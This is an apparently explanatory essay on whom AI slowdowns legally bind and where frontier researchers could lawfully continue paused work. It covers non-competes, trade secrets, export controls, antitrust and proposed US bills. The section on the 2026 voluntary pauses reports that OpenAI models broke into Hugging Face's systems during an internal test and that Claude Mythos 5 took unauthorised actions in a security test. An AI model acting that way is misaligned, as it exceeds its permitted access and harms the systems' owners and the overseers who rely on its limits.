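# How the legal reach of an AI slowdown shapes where frontier researchers could go

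## Whom a slowdown binds and where a researcher could go

An AI slowdown is a deliberate limit on how fast or how far developers improve the most capable AI models. A company can adopt one for itself, a legislature can impose one, or several governments can agree on one. These limits usually target companies and their training runs. But frontier researchers, the people who improve these models by designing, training or scaling them, can change employer or country. If a limit stops a project in one place, they may be able to continue it elsewhere, and how easily depends partly on whom the limit legally binds.

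Suppose a lab in San Francisco stops a researcher's project on making training runs larger, and she wants to continue it. If the lab chose to stop, she could resume the work at a nearby startup. If Congress required the lab to stop, the startup would have to stop too, and she would have to look abroad. If the law also covers US citizens abroad and she is one, a job in London might be unlawful for her as well, though it would be lawful for a colleague who came to California on a work visa.

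### Three forms of slowdown and four exits

A voluntary pause is a slowdown that some companies choose or pledge to adopt without a law requiring it. A US statute would also bind companies that never agreed to slow down. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Under an allied restriction, the United States and some partner countries would each write a limit into their own law. A global restriction would extend this arrangement to rivals such as China.

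A slowdown can limit or forbid a broad or narrow range of AI development. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced development outright. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for steps by single companies, then by companies across democracies, then by governments worldwide. He adds that pacing does not mean halting model training, so a researcher under that kind of slowdown might keep her job and much of her project.

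An exit is a job in which a researcher could lawfully continue the restricted work. The nearest exit is a US startup that has made no pledge, including one she founds herself. Farther off are the foreign offices of US firms, where she could change country and keep her employer. The legal form of such an office matters. It may be a branch, which is part of the American company, or a controlled affiliate, which is a separate company organised abroad that a US parent owns or controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, includes foreign branches in its main definition of who counts as American but leaves out subsidiaries organised abroad. The US sanctions on Cuba are broader. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States*, they cover any company, wherever organised, that US citizens, residents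 or companies own or control.

Some labs in allied countries have no American parent, such as Ineffable Intelligence, a British company that David Silver left Google DeepMind to found and that was recruiting AI researchers in January (Fortune, 2026). The only other option for researchers is to work for Chinese or Gulf employers. China is not among the partners with which the United States would most naturally write matching laws, and a Gulf state might or might not join.

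### What a rule can hold a person by

A rule can bind a researcher only through some fact about her, her job or her tools. Five kinds of fact are available, and a rule based on any one of them would fail to cover some researchers.

A company's promise to slow down is the weakest of these constraints. The company can cancel a researcher's project and move her to other work, but its promise gives it no control over what she does after she resigns. The promise also doesn't bind companies that never made it.

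A non-compete clause can delay a researcher's move a little longer by barring her from joining or founding a rival for some time after she leaves. These clauses are largely unenforceable in California, where *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, and *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* applies this rule wherever and whenever the employee signed. British law upholds non-competes that reasonably protect a legitimate business interest. TechSpot reports that Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, uses terms of six months for individual contributors on important projects and up to a year for senior researchers, some of whom stay on full pay during that time. Even a valid non-compete expires, and it binds only the employer's own former staff. It also exists to protect the employer's business,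 so an employer with no commercial reason to enforce it can waive it.

American laws usually apply according to where people act, so they bind anyone working inside the country, whatever their nationality. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023) explains that courts read a federal statute as territorial unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. Even a ban on any "person or entity" developing superintelligence would probably apply only in the United States if Congress added nothing about conduct abroad. The ban would then not cover researchers who left and did all their work abroad. But the report notes that the territorial principle also covers conduct that takes place only partly inside a country, so a researcher in London who runs experiments on computers in Texas could not assume that the ban didn't apply to her.

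A nationality rule binds a country's citizens, and sometimes its permanent residents, wherever they are. In the leading American case, *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld fines against Harry Blackmer, a US citizen who had moved to France in 1924 and ignored two subpoenas to return and testify at a criminal trial in Washington. A court had fined him $30,000 for each subpoena and ordered that the money be taken from his property in the United States. The justices held that Congress has the power to bind citizens abroad, and that whether a particular statute does so depends on its wording. Officials already use that power for some kinds of work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires Americans abroad to get a licence even for employment that they know may assist certain foreign weapons programmes.

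Jurisdiction based on nationality doesn't cover foreign researchers who have left the country or never lived there. It is also hard to enforce abroad. American investigators generally need the host government's consent, and some extradition treaties cover only acts that are crimes in both countries. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent case law on American crimes committed abroad is scarce, and suggests that the obstacles may have become too great. Blackmer was easier to penalize because he had left property behind. A researcher with a house in California would be similarly exposed if Congress provided for seizure.

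Controls on technology or chips restrict what knowledge a researcher can share or which machines she can use. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a diagram in a San Francisco office can be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) apply this rule to source code as well, and require a licence only where an ordinary export of the same material to that country would need one. The rule leaves large gaps. Research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share is exempt, as is research that uses publicly available information, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*. A good part of what makes a frontier researcher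 valuable, such as a sense of which experiment to try next, would be hard to describe as an item on a control list.

Chips are easier to describe and count. If a government keeps advanced chips from a foreign lab, a researcher may lawfully join the lab but find she can do little there. Withholding chips does not constrain labs that already own enough or can buy them from someone else.

### One job offer in London

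Researchers fall into four legal groups. Both a territorial limit and a nationality rule can reach US citizens. Permanent residents are foreign nationals with a lasting right to live in the United States, and export-control law treats them and protected refugees the same as citizens. Temporary visa holders must obey a territorial limit while they are in the United States, and they are the group affected by deemed-export rules. Foreign nationals already working abroad are ordinarily outside all of these rules, unless an American company employs them or they handle controlled American technology.

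Suppose Britain has no limit of its own, and a British lab with no American owner offers one person from each group the same job doing restricted work in London. Three of them work for a US firm in San Francisco. The fourth is a French citizen at the firm's London subsidiary.

| Who receives the offer | If US law binds only work inside the United States | If US law also follows citizens and permanent residents |
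|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Lawful once she works in London | Unlawful |
| Permanent resident | Lawful once she works in London | Unlawful while she keeps that status |
| Temporary visa holder | Lawful once she works in London | Lawful once she has left the United States |
| French citizen already in London | Lawful | Lawful |

A voluntary pause would leave the job lawful for everyone, so contracts would determine how soon each researcher could take it. This would reverse the order of who is freest to move. The French citizen, whom US law hardly affects, may have to wait out a British non-compete for months, while her Californian colleagues can probably start when they like.

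In San Francisco, the visa holder's employer may need a licence before showing her controlled source code that a citizen colleague can read freely. Yet under a nationality rule she, unlike the citizen, could take the job in London. Any controlled technology she knew would remain controlled after she moved, and sharing it with her new colleagues might need a separate licence.

Small changes in the law's wording would change the results in the table. The existing rule on American help for advanced chip production in China exempts individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in listed partner countries. If Congress copied that exemption into an AI law, the citizen could join the British lab as long as Britain was on the list, but would still have to refuse a similar offer from Beijing. If Britain adopted a matching limit, the British job would be unlawful for all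 four, regardless of nationality.

### Lawful moves and likely moves

A common objection to an American slowdown is that the work would continue elsewhere. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if the labs would not. Brookings, a Washington think tank, replied in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* that a US moratorium "would have no force internationally". It argued that foreign companies and governments would keep investing in large AI systems, and that the resulting advances, know-how and jobs would leave the United States at a disadvantage.

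The argument assumes that the law can restrict AI work only by where it is done. This matters little for a foreign lab with foreign staff, because neither a territorial limit nor a nationality rule would bind them, though control over chips might still slow them down. The assumption matters much more for an American who wants to join that lab, because since *Blackmer* there has been little doubt that Congress can forbid her to do the work abroad if it says so plainly. Brookings does not consider such a law.

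But Brookings also made a point that counts against such a law. It expected violations to be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power have so many innocent uses. Brookings was discussing training inside the United States, and it would presumably be even harder to find out what one American does at a company in another country.

The Brookings argument also moves quickly from the existence of jobs abroad to a loss for the United States. Statutes, contracts and court decisions determine whether a researcher may lawfully take a job, but evidence on whether she would take it has to come from what people do. There is some evidence that frontier researchers change employers readily. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the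 data firm Zeki that Fortune (2026) reported in August. DeepMind was hiring about two such people for each one who left, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023.

Three American companies hired 60% of the leavers. That is a lot of movement, but all four companies were hiring for frontier work at the time, and the figures record people's employers without showing how many of them moved house. Silver's case has the same limitation, since he left a lab headquartered in London for a company registered in Britain. Emigrating because one's project has become illegal at home is a much bigger step than changing employers. A visa holder may stay in California because her children are at school there, even if she could lawfully leave for London. A citizen who could not lawfully leave may still go if she decides that nobody will prosecute her.

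## A voluntary pause and the freedom to change employer

By December 2026, the slowdown at American labs consisted of company decisions and pledges not backed by law. OpenAI acted first, stopping some of its training for two weeks in August after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces Anthropic's decision to two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute.

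Both pauses were partial. The companies halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, because they thought their training environments had helped cause the trouble. Staff still had other work to do, and Anthropic had already begun moving about 150 product engineers onto security in April. A researcher whose training run stopped for two weeks in August lost little and could hardly have negotiated a new job in that time.

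The incidents also prompted more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories are presumably less likely than their colleagues to leave a lab because it slows down. But they asked for a mechanism that would cover the whole industry, and some may see little point in their own lab stopping alone.

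### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing. Only its first step was a commitment Anthropic could carry out alone. The company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. His proposals for legislation and international coordination depended on governments.

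The replies came within hours. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now includes the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes none of the three giving a number or a date. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise their campaign would look like a bid to capture the regulators.

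Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 29 September, a day after OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, he told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Of the September statements, this one matters most to a researcher, because it describes a company cancelling work she might want to continue. Amodei, by contrast, had written that pacing does not mean halting training.

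On the same day Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the pact's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies undertook four things, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out one by one:

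1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
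4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company remedies any problems.

They also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and left open whether the measures should one day become law.

None of this limits the pace of development. The four commitments include no ceiling on computing power or capability and no duty to stop training during an audit. At first they had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and publish a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a first board review. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

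The Accord could slow a company indirectly. If an auditor found a serious fault in a training process, a conscientious board might stop the run until engineers had repaired it, but that would be the board's own decision. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as a deliberately light-touch pact under which the industry polices itself, and notes that Amodei called it only "a start". Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Read the deal*, 2026).

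So the rest of this section considers a partly hypothetical voluntary pause, in which some labs stop certain projects for months or years while others carry on. This would be a longer and more deliberate version of what OpenAI and Anthropic did for a few weeks.

### Whom a company's promise binds

The Accord gives its signatories no new power over staff who resign. They agreed only to set up controls and audits inside their own firms. A court seems unlikely to treat the document as a contract, since Trump called it "morally binding". Even if a court did, a contract cannot impose duties on someone who never agreed to it.

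Inside the company, though, a pause can reach further than an American statute. Managers in San Francisco run the company's foreign branches and control its subsidiaries, so they can cancel a project in London as easily as one in their own office. A researcher at a paused lab therefore gains nothing by asking for a transfer abroad, but she can still join a rival in London or San Francisco.

This works only if the owner controls the company. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings that the New York Times obtained, but that minority stake would not let it cancel an Anthropic training run.

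A researcher also can't infer much about whether a company would pause from its signing of the Accord. Mark Zuckerberg signed it for Meta while distancing himself from calls for a slowdown, as Rugaber and colleagues note. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped a line of research and Meta did not, Meta would be the obvious place for her to continue it, and it has more computing power than any startup she could found.

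### What a lab can hold a leaver to

Suppose Anthropic tried to extend its pause to former staff by adding a contract clause that barred them from training models above a certain size for two years after leaving. In California the clause would almost certainly fail under section 16600, because training such models would still be a lawful occupation. Its narrow scope would not make it enforceable, since in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for restraints that leave most of a person's profession open.

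Under section 16600.5, in force since 2024, an employer that signs a void non-compete with an employee, or attempts to enforce one, commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue for damages and legal fees. Californian law does let an employer forbid competing work during employment, so it could bar the researcher from building a rival lab in her evenings. Once she has left, she can probably recruit her old team. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare Services* (2018), a state appeal court struck down a clause that barred former employees from soliciting their colleagues.

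Under an exception in section 16601, a person who sells a business, or all her shares in one, can validly promise the buyer not to compete with it. This matters in AI because large labs buy small ones. A founder whose startup a lab has bought may have a binding non-compete, while an engineer the lab hired in the ordinary way has none.

Elsewhere in the United States, whether an employer can enforce a non-compete depends on the state. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on most non-competes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside before it took effect, and the Commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Massachusetts generally limits non-competes to twelve months and requires the employer to pay half the person's salary during that time or provide other agreed compensation. Florida, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that allows restraints of up to four years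 on some highly paid staff. Economists have found that people change jobs less where courts enforce non-competes.

California treats these clauses as void wherever an employee signed them, but courts in other states need not agree. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, left in 2024 for a rival's California arm and argued that California law should decide whether his one-year non-compete was valid. A federal appeals court applied the law of Massachusetts, where DraftKings has its headquarters, and upheld an order that kept him from competing anywhere in the country. A researcher in a lab's Boston office might therefore still be bound by her non-compete after moving to San Francisco.

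Location can make a large difference to how soon a researcher can change employer. Google DeepMind's terms in London impose a paid waiting period of six months to a year before a researcher can start at a competitor. For a senior researcher, that is many times longer than OpenAI's August pause. Unlike a pause, the waiting period also keeps a capable person from doing frontier work anywhere while it lasts.

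#### What she may carry in her head

A Californian lab has more legal power to protect its secrets than to keep its staff. A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Unpublished training methods, source code and the results of failed experiments can all qualify. An employee who leaves can use her general skill and experience elsewhere, but the lab's trade secrets still belong to the lab, even if she has memorised them and taken no files.

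The line between general skill and trade secrets is hard to draw in AI research. A researcher is free to use her sense of when a large training run is about to go wrong, but she is probably misusing a secret if she reproduces her old lab's exact mixture of training data from memory. Much of what she knows falls between these cases, such as which of five promising ideas failed. A court would have to ask how specific the knowledge was and whether others in the field already had it.

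The law generally does not bar a researcher from a job merely because of what she knows. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge who restricts someone's new employment needs evidence that the employee threatens to misuse a secret, and may not rely on the employee's knowledge alone. California's courts have also rejected the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge block a move because the employee could not help drawing on her former employer's secrets. Courts in some other states have accepted the doctrine. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at a competitor for about five months.

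Researchers have less freedom to change employer if they are accused of taking files with them. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 to found a startup. Uber bought the startup, Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, and Uber settled with shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. In 2025 xAI accused an engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential material before taking a job at OpenAI, and a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The trade-secret claim led to a restriction that a non-compete could not have imposed in California.

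xAI had more trouble when it went after the new employer. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging a campaign to obtain its secrets by hiring its staff. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had described what its former employees did without showing misconduct by OpenAI. Hiring people who know secrets is lawful if the employer neither seeks nor uses them.

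All this affects how much of a paused project a researcher could continue at a new employer. She can change jobs within days, but the code, the trained model and the records of earlier experiments stay behind. She has to rebuild what she can from public knowledge and her own skill, and her new colleagues have to be able to show that she did. A large competitor has lawyers for this, but the mere prospect of a lawsuit may frighten a startup's investors.

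#### What she leaves on the table

Labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. A researcher who resigns eighteen months into a $4 million grant that vests in equal monthly portions over four years keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. This forfeiture is lawful even in California, where the state's Supreme Court upheld a similar one in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), reasoning that an employee who resigns early has not earned the remaining shares. But an employer may not take back earned benefits because a person joined a competitor. In 1965, the same court voided a pension plan term that allowed this.

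Unvested shares thus give employees a reason to stay without legally binding them, and a rival can compensate them for the shares they would lose by leaving. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A slowdown could weaken the incentive to stay by lowering the shares' expected value or delaying when employees can sell them. Altman has said that OpenAI will not go public in 2026 because it has too much safety work to do. But Anthropic was preparing in September for a stock-market listing that might value it at more than $2 trillion, according to Basu, and its employees had an unusually good reason to stay for it.

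### Why labs cannot agree not to hire each other's people

If contracts with employees can't stop researchers from leaving a paused lab to continue the work elsewhere, the labs might consider agreeing not to recruit from each other. In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of them not to cold-call each other's employees. The department considered the agreements unlawful in themselves, so it would not have to prove that they had caused harm. The companies settled at once and promised to make no such agreements for five years.

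The private lawsuits cost the companies more. Engineers and other staff argued that the agreements had held down their pay, since unexpected calls from recruiters are one way workers learn what other employers would pay them. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel eventually paid $415 million to settle the claims of about 64,000 workers.

The rules have become stricter since. In January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission warned in *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* that an agreement between companies not to recruit or hire each other's staff can be a crime, even if it is informal and unwritten. Prosecutors have had limited success with such charges. In 2022 a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive in one of the first criminal trials over no-poach agreements. But that would not reassure a lab's lawyers much,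 because the civil claims that could follow are large.

The 2010 settlement left a narrow opening for joint projects. Companies could restrict recruiting where a legitimate collaboration reasonably required it, as when two firms lend engineers to one development team. Labs that jointly built a testing facility might agree not to poach each other's staff who had been sent there. A general hiring freeze would be much harder to justify as a necessary part of a pause.

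A hiring pact would also do little for the pause. If OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped a certain kind of training, a researcher who moves from one to the other cannot resume it. The pact would restrict thousands of harmless job changes like this one. It would not prevent the few that undermine the pause, which are moves to companies that have not paused, because those companies would have no reason to sign.

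### Whether labs may agree to pause at all

An agreement on the pace of development raises an antitrust problem of its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks like one. In 1969 the Justice Department brought a similar case against the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year without a trial.

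A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Labs that said a race was making AI unsafe would be relying on much the same argument. They could respond that they were only setting a safety standard, which courts judge more leniently by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. That defense would be stronger if the agreement resembled a common test that models must pass than if it resembled a cap on everyone's progress.

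*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was an early attempt to design around the difficulty. In their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They all resume once they have studied the danger and met agreed safety conditions. The paper describes four ways to organise this: developers could do it voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, hire the same auditor to coordinate them, or be required to do it by law. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea desirable but saw antitrust law as one of the main obstacles, especially where developers deal directly with each other.

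Separate decisions carry much less legal risk. A company may stop a project because a rival has done so, as long as the two have not agreed on it. The pauses of August and September apparently needed nobody's permission for this reason. Altman had a point when he said, in ABC News's account, that OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, since he was talking about what a company does alone. Amodei, who was talking about limits that several companies set together, was also right that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

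The government could support a pause in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, although private plaintiffs could still sue. The Defense Production Act gives firms an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Congress could also write an exemption for pausing. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, would help lead the White House group that deals with the labs. His role presumably makes a federal lawsuit over the Accord's regular meetings less likely, but he cannot grant immunity from suits by states or customers.

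The case against an exemption is that it would benefit the leading labs. A pause among them could preserve their lead, especially if they also helped write the standards that newcomers must meet. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some force here, but it applies less to an exemption that is short, public and limited to named kinds of training.

An exemption would affect researchers mainly by bringing more companies into the pause. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all stopped the same work, researchers could not continue it by moving between them, though they could still join startups. Permission for companies to coordinate on training would not automatically cover hiring.

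### What researchers who left have actually built

Investors have given departing researchers very large sums. Mira Murati left her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that July, at a valuation of $12 billion. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and it raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025. In autumn 2025 Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, announced $300 million for Periodic Labs, which applies AI to physics and chemistry. Humans&, whose founders include former Anthropic, xAI and Google staff, raised $480 million in January 2026.

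Murati's case also suggests how long this exit takes. She was one of the best-known people in the industry and had hired a strong team from OpenAI, but it still took her nearly ten months after leaving to raise the $2 billion. Her company released its first product, a service for adapting open models that other companies had trained, in October 2025, a year after she left. A researcher who founded a lab to get around a six-month pause would probably still be recruiting when the pause ended.

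Money limits what such a company can do even after it opens. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026, fifteen times the $2 billion Murati raised. A startup with $2 billion can test new training methods and build specialised models, but it can't easily match the largest training runs of a company that raises money on OpenAI's scale. Leaving for a startup is therefore much more useful to a researcher whose restricted work is a new algorithm than to one who works on making the largest runs bigger.

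Joining an existing lab is faster, and senior people do it often. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines about six months later. Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in January 2026. That month, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had co-founded Thinking Machines with Murati, returned to OpenAI. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, calculated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

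None of these people left because of a slowdown, since they all moved before the first training pause in August 2026. The usual explanations were money, research freedom, disagreements with management or a wish to start something new. Their moves show that Californian law and American investors make it easy to leave, but not how many people would leave because their project had stopped.

When the pace of AI did influence a researcher's departure, the researcher usually thought it was too fast. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 partly over how it handled safety. Sutskever promised that his new company would work free of short-term commercial pressure. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, shortly before the industry's leaders publicly supported a slowdown. Anthropic's history suggests that such departures can also speed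 up the race, since people who left to be more careful built one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

### Whether investors or chip suppliers could close the exit

A startup needs investors and chip suppliers, and they might be able to enforce a pause that the law does not. A venture fund could decline to back a company founded to continue what OpenAI had stopped, and Nvidia, which signed the Accord, could decline to sell it processors. Each may refuse on its own, because American law generally lets a business choose its customers. Since few companies can supply computing power on a frontier scale, two or three refusals might be enough to keep a newcomer small.

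So far the suppliers have done the opposite and invested in new labs. Nvidia and its competitor AMD invested in Thinking Machines. Nvidia also backed Periodic Labs and Humans&, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Nvidia and Google's parent company had put money into Safe Superintelligence. A chip designer gains when many labs compete for its products, and a slowdown among its largest customers would give it more reason to look for new ones. Nvidia's commitments under the Accord cover controls and audits, but not whom it supplies. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out chips on a vast scale, are not signatories, although Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting.

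Investors would find it even harder to refuse to fund companies that kept going during a pause. There are many investors, and each one that refuses leaves a better deal for the next. If several leading labs paused, a startup that continued would have less competition and could hire frustrated researchers, which would make it attractive to venture capitalists. Investors could agree not to fund such companies, but a joint boycott would run into the same antitrust law as a joint pause.

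Investors might more plausibly attach conditions to their money. A fund worried about lawsuits or its reputation could require a new lab to hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee, as the six signatories have promised to do. The lab could meet all of these conditions and keep training, because the Accord includes no commitment to stop.

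## A US law that stops at the border

An Act of Congress would bind every developer in the country, so researchers could not avoid it by moving to a US startup, as they could with a voluntary pause. Investors and chip suppliers have so far been eager to back new labs, but they would then have a legal reason to stay away.

How tightly a statute closes the startup exit depends on what it restricts. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill covers systems trained on 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would start at once and last until the new agency, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, had its full staff and its rules. A well-funded startup can easily reach that threshold. Nvidia's H100, a chip in wide use since 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10,000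 of them would need about a month:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million. The $2 billion Murati raised would pay for more than a hundred such runs, so her company would have to stop this work along with OpenAI.

Smaller training runs would remain lawful under the pause. A researcher with an idea for a new training algorithm could keep testing it on small models at her current lab, so she might have little reason to leave. But the range of lawful runs could change, because the department's secretary could move the threshold as the technology advances, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

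The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate research, and concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier labs have already built. Reason is hostile to the bill, but its reading of the list seems fair. If it is right, a startup couldn't avoid the ban by downloading someone else's model, since possession would be enough, and a venture fund that paid for the work would also break the law.

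The penalties are much heavier than the loss of unvested shares, which is what a researcher risks by joining a rival during a voluntary pause. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals, who could include a researcher who joined a startup doing the forbidden work, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Reason, the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Wilkins reports that employees could also face ten-year bans from the industry.

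Researchers could again move to some startups after the pause. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans to the department before development and get final approval before public release. A startup with a charter could hire researchers for work that the rules allowed. Getting a charter would presumably be easier for a company that already had a large compliance staff.

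### What Congress has before it

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced the bill on 3 September, and Sanders and Casar presented it on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

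The odds have since improved somewhat. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI*, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced development at the top of their agenda. The sponsors will have to start again, because unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January. Casar has suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks it might win some Republican votes.

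A US law mandating a pause would probably need the support of two thirds of each house of Congress, enough to override a veto. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described the technology as a race that the United States is winning. He was talking about AI controls in general, but his remarks suggest that he would veto a mandatory pause.

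An older Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), went to the commerce committee as S. 4214 on 25 March. It would instead stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress both passed laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains and the local effects of data centres, and expressly ended the moratorium. The bill covers any site that is used for AI at scale, or that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. It counts neighbouring buildings under common control as one data centre, so a company could not stay below 20 megawatts by dividing a site among its subsidiaries.

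This moratorium would not ban training models. Existing data centres could keep running, and a researcher could leave a lab for a startup that rented space in one of them. But the supply of computing power would stop growing, which would hurt new companies more than those that already own large numbers of chips.

The bill would affect foreign offices through its export rules. It would bar exports of chips and computers for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without laws comparable to those it requires Congress to pass. These include government approval of AI products before release and policies to prevent job losses from AI, so Britain would probably not qualify at first. A London office could use the chips it already had but couldn't legally import more from the United States. It also couldn't legally buy American chips second-hand from a French or British company, because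 the ban covers reexports and transfers within a country.

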